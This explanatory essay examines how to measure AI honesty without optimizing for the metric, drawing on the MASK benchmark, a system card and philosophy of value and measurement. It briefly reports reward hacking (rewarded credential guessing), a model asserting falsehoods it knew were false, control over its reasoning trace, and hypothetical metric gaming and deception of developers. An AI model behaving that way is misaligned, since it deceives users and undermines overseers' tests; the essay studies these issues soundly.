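# Measuring AI safety without optimizing for the measure, if human values cannot be formalized

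## Metrics, targets and diagnoses

Much of the everyday work in AI safety is measurement. Before a company releases a language model, its staff run it through thousands of test situations, count how often some unwanted behaviour appears, and publish the rates. Some critics argue that no formula, rule set or score can capture what people value, including honesty and fairness. If they are right, it is unclear what the published rates are useful for and whether anyone should try to improve them.

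Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a small version of this problem in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the new model Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a lower score for honesty under pressure than other recent Claude models had received. A developer with such a score could train the model on the test until the score recovers. It could disregard the score and rely on the judgement of people who have worked with the model. Or it could treat the score as a symptom, find its cause, and keep the test well away from training.

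### What the honesty score measures

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. A model can be wrong without lying, since a lie requires saying something one believes to be false. Each test item therefore includes a prompt in which honesty conflicts with another aim, such as making a grant proposal or a press statement more persuasive. The test also asks the model the underlying factual question three times in neutral wording, and adds two indirect questions when the answer is a yes or a no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model then converts each answer into a definite value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a program compares the values. The program records a lie when the statement made under pressure differs from the belief. The honesty score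 is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of items on which the model lies.

Honesty is the *construct* here, the property we want to know about. MASK is a *metric*, a procedure that assigns a number to a system or its behaviour. Nobody can observe honesty directly, so we use the number as a substitute, and a metric used this way is a *proxy*.

MASK's score is an imperfect proxy for honesty in several ways. It counts only false statements, so it misses deception by silence. The scoring rule does not count an evasive answer as a lie, nor an answer on a subject where the model's neutral replies contradict each other. A model that dodged every awkward question would score 100%. In a 2025 comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of items, which makes its score about 73%, yet none of the leading models gave a plainly honest answer more than 46% of the time. The grading also contains errors.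 When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 items by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases.

MASK is still a better proxy for honesty than the tests developers had been using, which mostly measured factual correctness. Across 27 models, correctness rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly), while the honesty score tended to fall (−0.60). A developer who used only correctness tests would have seen steady progress and missed the decline in honesty scores.

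### How training turns a metric into a target

How much harm a flawed proxy does depends on where in training it is used. A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training starts with example text, much of it from the public internet. The model predicts the next word, and a program compares the prediction with the word that follows and adjusts each number slightly to make that word more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue text fluently, but it has not yet learned to help anyone. In a later stage, called post-training, it answers questions or attempts whole tasks. A person, a program or another model gives each attempt a numerical score, called a reward, and the same kind of small adjustment makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

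Only the reward determines these later adjustments, regardless of what the developer intended by it. During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some environments for teaching the model to use a computer had accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in environments outside the training set, and Anthropic removed the faulty training environments from future runs.

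Suppose a developer used the MASK score as the reward. Training would favour anything that lowers the count of lies. The model could become more honest, but it could also learn to evade questions under pressure, give muddled answers to the neutral questions, or recognise prompts written in the style of MASK and behave well only on those. All of these can earn the same reward, and the model is likely to learn whichever is easiest to reach through the small adjustments made in training.

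A metric becomes a *target* when someone trains, selects or rewards a system, or the people who build it, for improving the number. The MASK score is a target for a research team whose bonuses depend on it, even if the score is never used in training. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process favours outcomes that score well on a metric. Using the score as a reward over millions of adjustments to a model applies far more pressure than using it to choose between two finished models. Measures tend to lose their meaning under optimization pressure, which social scientists call Campbell's law or Goodhart's law.

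*Diagnostic use* of a metric means treating it as evidence about the construct, without training, selecting or rewarding anything for the score itself. This requires a *held-out evaluation*, a test kept out of training so that its result remains evidence. At a minimum, the test items must not appear among the training examples and the score must not serve as a reward. A stricter rule would also forbid choosing between training methods by their scores. *Screening*, in which a developer tests a finished model and accepts or rejects it, is somewhere between diagnostic use and use as a target, because it involves selection but no training on the test.

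Keeping a test out of training data takes care. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had ended up in the training data of its model GPT-4, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the case as typical. MASK has 1,000 public items, which any company can train on, deliberately or accidentally. Scale AI, the data company that helped build the test, describes a further private set of 500. A much higher score on the public items than on the private ones would suggest that a model had learned the items rather than honesty. Anthropic ran public items on Mythos 5.1 and relied on its own separation between tests and training. Apart from exceptions marked in the system card, its alignment tests do not share prompts, tooling or detailed scenario designs with training.

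A single project can use metrics both as targets and for diagnosis. In one Anthropic project, AI agents worked on repairing specific faults in models. For each fault, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks, while a further benchmark stayed hidden from them. A gain on the hill-climbing benchmarks could mean that the agents had repaired the fault or that they had fitted their method to the tests. A gain on the hidden benchmark is better evidence of a repair because the agents could not see that benchmark.

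### Reading a score as evidence

The fall in Mythos 5.1's honesty score shows what a metric can reveal when it is used for diagnosis. Anthropic traced the drop to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users arrive. When those instructions called for false claims, such as that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its predecessors to write them. Researchers can read the model's *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate text it writes while working towards an answer. There, the model noted that the claim was false but wrote it anyway, partly because it judged the request to be "low-harm".

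A separate automated audit, by contrast, found the model somewhat more honest than earlier models, with fewer false claims to have finished a task and less flattery of the user. In about 4,100 investigations, AI investigators drew the model into varied situations and graded its behavior. The lower MASK score is therefore good evidence that the model follows instructions to assert falsehoods, but rather weak evidence that it deceives people on its own initiative. The trace may also be less revealing, because Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 better than most of its predecessors at controlling what it writes there.

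Bayes' rule gives "good evidence" and "poor evidence" an exact meaning. Let H be a hypothesis and E a test result. In its odds form the rule is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds on the hypothesis after the result, and the first term on the right is the odds before it. The last term is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If the ratio is exactly 1, even an impressive result is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

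If a disease affects 10 people in 1,000, and a blood test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who do not, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/10, or 9. The odds of illness start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99, and a positive result moves them to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. The test is informative, since a positive result raises the probability of illness from 1% to about 8%, but a patient who tests positive is still probably well. Counting people gives the same answer, since 9 of the 10 ill people and 99 of the 990 healthy people test positive, so 9 of the 108 people who test positive are ill.

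Now suppose that people who fear a positive result can take a pill that clears the marker from their blood but doesn't treat the disease. If enough of the ill take it, they test positive only 10% of the time, the same rate as the healthy. The ratio of these two rates falls to 1, so a result no longer changes the odds that someone is ill, even though the laboratory is running the same test.

The strength of the evidence from a high score on an honesty test depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that an honest model gets that score divided by the chance that a dishonest one does. The second chance is hard to estimate because nobody has a supply of models already known to be dishonest in the relevant way. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes two approaches to the same difficulty in tests for misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that developers did not intend.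 Researchers can check whether a model is capable of fooling the tests, or they can plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the tests catch it. Redwood concludes that current work of neither kind strongly supports the claim that a test would catch a misaligned model. Until someone supplies better figures, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a reassuring score, and its value will remain open to dispute.

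### Three answers

*Formalization* means stating what people value as an explicit formula, rule set or numerical scale. *Anti-formalism* is the view that no such statement can be complete, and that nobody should therefore build a system to maximize one. People who take this worry seriously, whether or not they accept anti-formalism, have proposed roughly three ways to handle metrics.

The first approach is to improve the formalization until it is safe to optimize. It appeals to people who design training methods, because training needs a signal and a better signal gives a better model. In the anti-formalist critique *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) names four methods of this type. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's rankings of its answers. Constitutional AI uses written principles. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their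 behavior. In assistance games, the machine estimates a person's unknown goals while helping them. According to Spizzirri, all four assume that some formal object can hold human values.

Supporters of this answer can point out that MASK fixed a known confusion between honesty and accuracy, and that the next flaw may be just as fixable. Ren and colleagues hope that researchers will use the test to "measure and improve" honesty. They tried two remedies on small Llama models, an instruction to be truthful and an adjustment to the models' internal activity, and reported gains of between 6.6% and 13.1%. Neither remedy used the MASK score as a reward, but a developer who chose remedies by that score would still put some optimization pressure on it.

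The second answer is to replace metrics with judgement. It appeals to people who think that values have no common scale, and to people who study institutions and have seen metrics fail there. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology comes close to this answer. It proposes that an online platform run by AI replace its measure of user engagement with a regular review, in which engineers, independent researchers and affected users would ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. Some current practice already relies on judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator thezvi says that once the data are in, Anthropic's decisions about risk categories are "a function of vibes". Thezvi thinks that most of these decisions turn out well, but complains that outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed them.

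No one appears to argue in print for abandoning measurement completely. The Issues essay calls measurement unstable but not useless, and recommends using several metrics at once, each with an expiry date. Spizzirri disclaims any argument against specification itself, but objects to specifications that have stopped changing in response to what they govern. People who give the second answer actually think that final decisions should rest on judgement informed by numbers.

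The third answer is to use metrics only as evidence. It suits professional evaluators, and also anti-formalists who doubt that a score could capture all of honesty but still want to know when a model lies. Doctors learn from blood tests even though the tests contain no theory of health, and on this view an honesty score needs only a likelihood ratio some distance from 1. The drawback is that developers must leave a usable training signal unused, even when the score comes out badly in the weeks before a release. The score also has to affect some decision to be worth collecting, which gives somebody a reason to want a better one.

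## Why values might resist formalization

Anti-formalists have several distinct arguments. Some think that no set of rules can fully capture good judgement, and others that values have no common scale. Some doubt that anyone can translate a word like "honest" into neutral descriptions, and others expect any written statement of values to go out of date. A person could accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. The arguments also differ in how serious a problem they pose for a number like the honesty score of Mythos 5.1.

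### Rules and the particular case

Uncodifiability is the claim that no set of rules captures what a good person knows about how to act. *Virtue and Reason*, by the philosopher John McDowell (1979), develops this claim using the example of kindness. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason, so kindness involves a sort of knowledge. That knowledge has to cover more than other people's feelings, because a kind person can tell whether it matters more in a given situation that one person will be upset or that another has a right.

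McDowell, following Aristotle, expects that this knowledge cannot be written down as general principles that, together with the facts of a case, entail the right action. However subtle the principles, whoever wrote them would meet cases in which following them mechanically seemed wrong. This could happen even if the writer hadn't changed their mind, because the principles never captured everything they thought.

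McDowell argues that we need not assume a hidden formula to explain how moral judgement can be consistent. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that they are doing the same thing as before. Everything they wrote up to 1000 fits both our understanding of the rule and theirs. On McDowell's view, most people apply rules in the same way because they share a sense of which things are similar, which comes from common human nature and a shared way of life. Arithmetic depends on that sense as much as ethics does, so it is not a flaw in moral judgement that it depends on seeing a case correctly.

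This removes one reason to believe in a moral formula but does not show that none exists. McDowell accepts that adding 2 depends on a shared sense of similarity and still has a rule anyone can state. The argument that morality cannot be codified therefore rests on the prediction that exceptions to any proposed moral rule will keep turning up. McDowell expects an unprejudiced reader to find this plausible without much further argument.

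Generalists, the philosophers who defend moral principles, agree that context matters but deny that this prevents morality from being codified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark that is worth making because it is funny. Offensiveness may cancel that reason, and an unduly sombre mood may strengthen it, but a longer rule could include all of this. Generalists add that wise people get new cases right, which would be hard to explain if the relevant considerations and their exceptions followed no finite pattern. Intuitive judgments can still follow rules, as they do when speakers just hear that a sentence is ungrammatical.

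Some of their opponents reply that wisdom does not extend that far and can fail in wholly unfamiliar circumstances. The generalists still seem to have the stronger argument about whether any pattern exists. But the pattern could be far too long for anyone to write down, and a developer drafting rules for a model would then be little better off.

### Values without a common scale

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that fundamental values conflict. For example, justice may require punishment when mercy favors forgiveness. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that Berlin used "incommensurable" for values that nobody can fully realize together, while other writers use the word for quite different ideas. Conflicting values could still share a common scale, just as a family that cannot afford both a car and a holiday can still compare their prices. A stronger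 claim is that values have no common unit, so nobody can say fairness is worth 20 units more than pleasure. Even then, people might be able to rank them by importance.

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that a ranking can fail too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with a case from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as either a lawyer (A) or a clarinettist (B).

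1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A slightly improved legal career, A+, perhaps with a higher salary, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A. It is not, so A and B are not equally good.

A and B are then *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. No numerical score can represent this. Let u be a function that gives each option a number. Since neither A nor B is better, neither number can be larger, so u(A) = u(B). Since A+ is better than A, u(A+) > u(A). It follows that u(A+) > u(B), which would make A+ better than B, but it is not.

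The same thing can happen when someone grades a language model. Suppose a user shows the model a weak poem they wrote for a funeral, and the model drafts one candid reply and one comforting reply. A thoughtful grader might find neither better overall. Correcting a misplaced comma in the candid reply would improve it slightly, but would hardly make it better than the comforting one. If a scoring system had given the two drafts equal scores, however, that correction would be enough to rank the candid reply higher.

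Critics can resist this argument in several ways. Perhaps one career is better and we do not know enough to see it. Some philosophers argue that the logic of comparative words guarantees that, of any two things, at least one is at least as good as the other. The most influential objection, from John Broome and others, appeals to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not help. In the same way, one of the three ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) may hold between the two careers, although it is indeterminate which. The claim that A+ is not better than B would then be neither true nor false, and the argument would fail. Broome's own argument for this view relies on a principle to which philosophers have offered many counterexamples. But the vagueness view has the advantage of simplicity, since everyone already accepts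 that words can be vague.

Chang argues instead that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, even though neither was more creative and their fields differ too much for them to be exactly equal. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less talented than the last, from Michelangelo down to one plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. A small step up in talent should not make comparison impossible, so Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

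For scoring, this dispute matters less than it might seem, because a precise overall number for each career is more exact than the values it is supposed to represent, whether the two careers are on a par or it is indeterminate which is better. But comparisons are always made in some respect, and two options that are incommensurable in one respect can be easy to compare in another. For example, the legal career may clearly offer more financial security, and a grader who cannot rank the two replies about the poem can still count the false statements in each.

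### Thick concepts and practices

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams distinguished thin ethical concepts, such as "good" and "right", from thick ones, such as "courageous" and "cruel", which both describe and evaluate. One argument against formalization is that people need to understand what is bad about cruelty to recognize new cases of it. Cruel acts include beatings, jokes and silences, and someone without that understanding would find nothing that they all have in common. A definition in purely descriptive terms would therefore go wrong somewhere, even if it fit every case so far. For instance, a program that detected lies by comparing people's statements with their beliefs would count an actor's lines on stage as lies, while people would not because they understand what honesty is for.

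*Shapelessness* is the claim that the cases an evaluative concept applies to have no descriptive feature in common. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, emphasize how closely moral verdicts follow descriptive facts. We judge that breaking a promise was wrong, change our minds on learning that it saved a life, and change back on learning that many more people died as a result. They argue that a concept applies to things because of how those things are, which they think shapelessness cannot accommodate. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, does not find this argument against shapelessness compelling.

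A more damaging objection grants that people cannot define thick concepts neutrally but gives a more ordinary explanation. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen attributes the appearance of shapelessness to general factors that are not specific to evaluation. If so, "honest" may be no harder to define than many ordinary descriptive words. Also, even if the meaning of "cruel" provides no neutral definition, cruel acts might still share a neutral pattern. Someone who already knew which acts were cruel might discover that pattern later, and reflecting on the word's meaning cannot rule this out.

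*After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay on virtue ethics and AI in The Gradient, argues that people who value something want to promote it in its own manner, or "promote x x-ingly", rather than simply get as much of it as possible. For example, a scientist who cares about truth tries to spread it by publishing good research, while one who wanted only to maximize the number of true beliefs might turn to propaganda, bribery or fraud.

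The essay's main example is mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. Elegant proofs and strong theorems are signs of good mathematics, but Tao also looks for work that fits into a larger story and leads to more good work. The author concludes that there is a "type mismatch" between such values and an instruction to maximize a quantity. For example, an AI system that tried to maximize its lifetime transparency might deceive its developers now to stop them from making it less transparent later.

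Yet the essay itself contains something close to a formula. For an action *a* and a quality *x*, such as honesty, its proposed decision rule amounts to choosing the action with the highest value of:

U(a) = f(x-ness of a) + g(expected x-ness of later actions, given a)

Both f and g are bounded, and g has the narrower range. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 2. If an honest answer scores 9 on f and a lie scores 1, lying loses 8 points, and no amount of future honesty can add more than 2. The agent will not lie now to be more honest later, though it may accept a slightly less frank answer for a large future benefit. The author concedes in a note that one can describe such an agent as maximizing a utility function, although an unnatural-looking one. The argument from practices is therefore a strong objection to maximizing a total, but only a weak objection to formal description as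 such. The formula also leaves open the hardest part, which is judging how honest each action is.

Some researchers want to build better formal models of thick values rather than give up on models. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes two common ways of representing values. Preference rankings record that a user keeps scrolling, but do not show whether the user cares about what they find or is addicted to it. Written principles do not specify what a value is or how one value supports another. The paper's alternative, *thick models of value*, would restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without dictating which values anyone should hold. An assistant with such a model might recognize that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues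 acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so it is not yet much evidence that formalization can succeed.

### Concepts that change in use

The arguments so far would apply even if the world stayed the same, but Spizzirri adds one that depends on change. The original frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, was how a reasoning program can work out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Spizzirri's "extended frame problem" is that any fixed encoding of values relies on the concepts people had when they wrote it. An AI system in wide use then changes the world and creates situations those concepts don't cover, so the encoding comes to fit badly, partly because the system succeeded.

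Spizzirri's main example is transparency. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to produce clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect what happened inside it. "Transparency" could now mean a clear explanation or a faithful one, and the original encoding does not specify which. More training data may not help, because raters may still be judging clarity. Spizzirri thinks this differs from an ordinary change in the mix of cases a system meets, which developers can detect and correct with new examples.

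The example is less decisive than it looks. People have always been able to give plausible but false accounts of their own reasoning, and developers who had thought about this at the start would presumably have said they wanted true ones. On that reading, the developers had measured only the part of transparency that was easy to measure, so the concept did not split and the remedy is an additional test. Spizzirri's second example, in which users consent to things because a system has cultivated their trust, also describes something confidence tricksters have long done. The examples still support the more modest point that somebody has to notice the gap between what was measured and what was wanted, since a fixed test will not reveal it on its own.

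### The specification trap

Spizzirri's *specification trap* combines the extended frame problem with two older ones. One is *pluralism*, here the view that there are many values, with no common measure. The other is the *is-ought gap*, David Hume's observation that facts about how things are do not entail how they ought to be. The gap matters for AI because training data consist of facts about how things are. A record that someone preferred one answer to another looks the same whether they acted on a deep commitment, a passing whim or a misreading of the options.

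Each problem has a partial workaround, but Spizzirri's central claim is that the workarounds undermine one another. For example, developers of a system that moderates an online platform have to balance free expression against users' safety. They could try to bridge the is-ought gap by collecting many human decisions, hoping that rich enough data will reveal what people value. But if pluralism is true, the decisions conflict because the values do, and more data will give a more detailed record of the conflict.

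The developers could respond to pluralism by treating expression and safety as separate objectives. They would have to decide which objectives to include and how much each one matters, and the data cannot settle that because of the is-ought gap. The meaning of these objectives may also change as AI-written posts fill the platform. Fresh data would help the developers keep up, but it would still record what people chose, in categories that may already be out of date.

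Spizzirri claims, but does not claim to prove, that the known workarounds fail together, and that anyone who proposes a new one has to show how it avoids all three problems at once. "Undermine" may be too strong a word, because in most of these pairings the remedy for one problem leaves another unsolved without making it worse. A developer who combined several partial remedies could still build a better system, as Spizzirri accepts for systems with a limited task and outside supervision.

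The April 2026 version of the paper attributes the trap to *closure*, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. If having a specification were enough to cause the trap, human morality would be trapped too, since every institution and every human mind works from specifications of some kind. The circle also depends on treating each workaround as final. People who can revise both their rules and the concepts used to state them can respond when one workaround exposes another problem.

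Spizzirri calls a system closed if neither its objective nor the concepts it uses to interpret that objective can change in response to its own operation, even if its parameters keep changing. Regular retraining therefore does not make a system open, because a developer who replaces the objective every month still trains the system against a fixed target in between. Spizzirri admits there is force in the objection that "open specification" is only a placeholder for a solution. Somebody would also have to monitor an open system to see whether its values were developing well or drifting, and the standards for that monitoring could themselves become closed.

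### Choosing without a complete ranking

One reply to pluralism is to accept an incomplete ranking. Suppose experts rate three moderation policies from 0 to 10, first for free expression and then for safety. Policy P gets 9 and 3, Q gets 6 and 6, and R gets 5 and 5. Q is better than R on both counts, so the platform can reject R without deciding how to weigh safety against expression. No policy beats P or Q on both counts, so both are *undominated*, and the ratings don't determine which is better.

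Spizzirri regards this as an improvement on a single score, but objects that it only postpones the difficulty, since the platform must still adopt one policy. If the platform gives expression a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, P scores 9w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 6w, while Q always scores 6. P therefore wins only if w is above 0.5. The result depends on the weight, and on a pluralist view no weight is correct. The platform could choose one arbitrarily, which Spizzirri thinks would abandon the claim to follow human values, or ask a person every time, which is impractical for millions of posts. A higher-level rule for setting the weights would also be a value judgement, and people would disagree about it in the same way.

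The need to choose shows less than this suggests, because a person who becomes a clarinettist has not thereby judged music to be the better career. Chang describes strategies for such cases, such as making the competing values more specific or asking which option suits the shape of one's life. A system that never picks a dominated option, and picks freely among the others, has followed the values as far as they give guidance. Spizzirri's objection is stronger when one system makes the same kind of choice millions of times, because consistently breaking ties in one direction then works like a hidden weight. Someone who only measures the policies can report both ratings without choosing between them, but whoever acts on the report will still have to choose.

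### Judges that learn from examples

Another reply is that nobody needs to write the formula, even if nobody can. McDowell's own account of moral education supports this. In his account, pupils see what to do in a few cases, hear some talk about why, and go on to new cases without ever receiving a universal principle. Developers can try something similar by training a language model on many answers that people have graded and then asking it to grade new ones. The result is a *learned judge*, a model that scores cases even though nobody has stated the rule it follows.

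A learned judge is compatible with uncodifiability, even though a trained model can be called a formula because it is a very long calculation with fixed numbers in it. McDowell denies that a moral outlook can be reduced to principles that a person could state and apply mechanically. A good person's brain is also a physical mechanism, and that does not make the person's moral outlook codifiable. A learned judge could in principle learn a pattern too long for anyone to write down.

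McDowell argues that pupils can learn from so little because they already share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but it has not had a human upbringing. It could agree with human graders on every example so far and then diverge, as the learner did after reaching 1000. Whether human writing conveys enough of the shared sense of similarity is an empirical question. A judge therefore needs to be checked against human labels, as on MASK, and the check is most convincing for cases that resemble those it covered.

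Learning from examples does not by itself answer the other arguments. A judge that gives one number still has to put the candid reply and the comforting reply on a single scale. If it learned from the average of many people's ratings, it may also hide their disagreement. Spizzirri criticizes reward models trained on human preferences partly for this reason. Developers could reduce this problem by having the judge give separate ratings or letting it leave some replies unranked. A judge that developers train once and then freeze also keeps the concepts of its training data, however subtle they are.

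The most serious problem arises when developers train another model to maximize the judge's scores. This training can favour answers unlike anything in the judge's own training data, so the judge's good record on ordinary answers is little evidence that it will score these correctly. Spizzirri argues that any frozen judge is vulnerable to this problem.

The anti-formalist essay in The Gradient still relies on a learned judge. Its appendix proposes a reward model, most likely a language model, to rate how well each action exemplifies a quality such as kindness. The author would cap the total reward and use the trained system as the basis for a new judge if human experts found the new one better. These precautions should help, but Spizzirri would presumably see each new judge as another fixed target.

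A learned judge therefore does not need an explicit formula, but it is still a proxy. Its scores are evidence about kindness or honesty only to the extent that they agree with good human judgement.

### What the arguments would exclude

If McDowell is right about uncodifiability, no complete formula can decide every moral case correctly. His view still allows rules that hold for the most part and judges that follow no stated rule. The argument from thick concepts similarly rules out a neutral definition of a word like "honesty" that would fit every future case. *After Orthogonality* adds that even with a perfect measure of honest acts, maximizing their total would be a mistake.

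Incommensurability rules out a single scale for overall value. It does not rule out partial rankings, or scales for something narrower, such as how often a model asserts what it believes to be false. The extended frame problem and the specification trap rule out a fixed target, at least for a system capable enough to change the circumstances in which people set that target. People could still use a test that they keep revising, and both problems are reasons to keep looking for what the test misses.

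None of these arguments rules out measurement altogether. An anti-formalist who wanted to rule it out would need the further premise that we can learn about honesty from a number only if the number captures everything honesty is. McDowell, Chang and Spizzirri do not defend that premise.

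## Whether measuring something requires a formula for it

There is a respectable history behind the premise that we can learn about honesty from a number only if the number captures everything honesty is. In the early twentieth century, some scientists held that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it, so that length is whatever rulers measure and intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Philosophers call this view *operationalism*. If it were right, every metric would also be a definition, and we could not measure a value that nobody could define by a formula.

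Researchers who want to understand something rarely treat their measures this way. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of measuring an animal's hunger by the time since it last ate. A scientist who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will not define it as that time, because the time ignores how much energy the animal has used. The scientist can see this gap without a complete definition of hunger. Similarly, people who object that MASK overlooks evasive answers can tell that the test misses part of honesty without having a formula for it.

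### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Temperature is the standard example of a property that people measured before they could say what it was. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, the idea began with the fact that some things feel hotter than others. A column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness, but its height turned out to vary with what people felt. Observers agreed about the height, and they used the thermometer to find regularities they could not find by touch, such as that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of tiny particles, accounted for the mercury's expansion. By then scientists trusted the thermometer more than the sense of touch they had first checked it against.

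Checking a thermometer seems circular. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, one needs to know the true temperatures, which requires a thermometer that has already been checked. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang examines this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). One of his main examples is Henri Victor Regnault, a French physicist who in the 1840s compared thermometers of the same type with each other. If two mercury thermometers made from different glass disagree at high temperatures, they cannot both be right, whatever temperature is. Regnault preferred air thermometers because they agreed with each other better. Chang calls the wider process *epistemic iteration*, in which people use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

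The history of temperature shows that people can measure something before they have a theory of it, though not that a theory will always follow. Temperature turned out to obey fairly simple laws, but honesty may never do so. Even so, early instruments were useful before there was an agreed scale, when they could show only that one thing was hotter than another. Their readings would have been useful evidence even if no theory had followed.

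### Testing a test without a definition

Cronbach and Meehl wanted to know how psychologists could check a test without an authoritative standard to compare it with. An employer can check an aptitude test by seeing who later does the job well, but psychologists have no such criterion for anxiety. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test reflects the unobserved property researchers use it to study. Researchers establish it by working out what else should be true if the test reflects that property.

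Researchers can test whether a questionnaire measures anxiety without first defining anxiety. In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, questionnaire scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.) The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to people who know them, and psychiatric patients with anxiety should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should go with career aims. In the example, acquaintances' ratings of tenseness correlate 0.45 with the scores, anxious patients score highest, and career aims make almost no difference. These results fit the anxiety interpretation and make the ambition interpretation much less plausible.

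Cronbach and Meehl use the term *nomological network* for the statements that link a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. They think we will know exactly what anxiety is only when we know all the laws that involve it, and that the concept will stay somewhat vague until then. Researchers must still state enough of the network for others to test it. Anti-formalists can accept this requirement, because stating a few explicit, revisable claims about honest behaviour takes far less than writing a formula for honesty.

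Researchers can sometimes even put limits on how well a test measures something they cannot define. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 0.60², or 36%. Creativity's share would then be between 36% and 84%. Further studies could narrow this wide range.

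The same reasoning applies to Claude Mythos 5.1's lower score on MASK and better results in Anthropic's automated audit. If both methods measured a single trait, their results should have moved together. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations when a prediction like this fails: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was badly designed. Here the theory is probably wrong, because writing falsehoods on instruction and deceiving people on one's own initiative are probably separate traits. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to split a construct in this way, but they require fresh data to test the new version, because otherwise anyone could defend a bad test by redefining what it measures.

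Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron similarly argue that well-being researchers often collect correlations between questionnaires and avoid asking what well-being is, so a measure can pass the usual checks and still leave out something important.

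In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), Alexandrova doubts that one theory of well-being can serve every scientific purpose, but she does not conclude that well-being is unmeasurable. She recommends narrower theories for particular groups, such as young children. Someone studying children can then argue about what matters for a child and choose indicators accordingly. This approach suits AI evaluation quite well. People can discuss in detail, and test, whether a model reports unfinished work as finished, even if they never agree on a general theory of honesty.

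### The judgement beneath the numbers

Throughout this process, researchers use qualitative judgement to decide which predictions a construct supports and whether a surprising result discredits the test. The social psychologist Donald Campbell, for whom Campbell's law is named, came to think that all quantitative knowledge depends on this kind of judgement. In 1963 he and Julian Stanley had called experiments "the only means for settling disputes regarding educational practice". But in his 1974 address *Qualitative Knowing in Action Research*, quoted in Howe's *A Critique of Experimentalism* (2004), he urged social scientists to "reestablish the qualitative grounding of the quantitative".

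Campbell's reason was that we can test one belief only by taking a great many others for granted. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 2011, a reprint of a 1976 paper) illustrates this with an optical illusion. A person looks at two lines with arrowheads at their ends and judges that line b is longer, then measures them with a ruler and finds that line a is longer. To correct the first judgment, the person had to read the ruler by eye and assume that the lines kept their length and that the ruler did not stretch between measurements.

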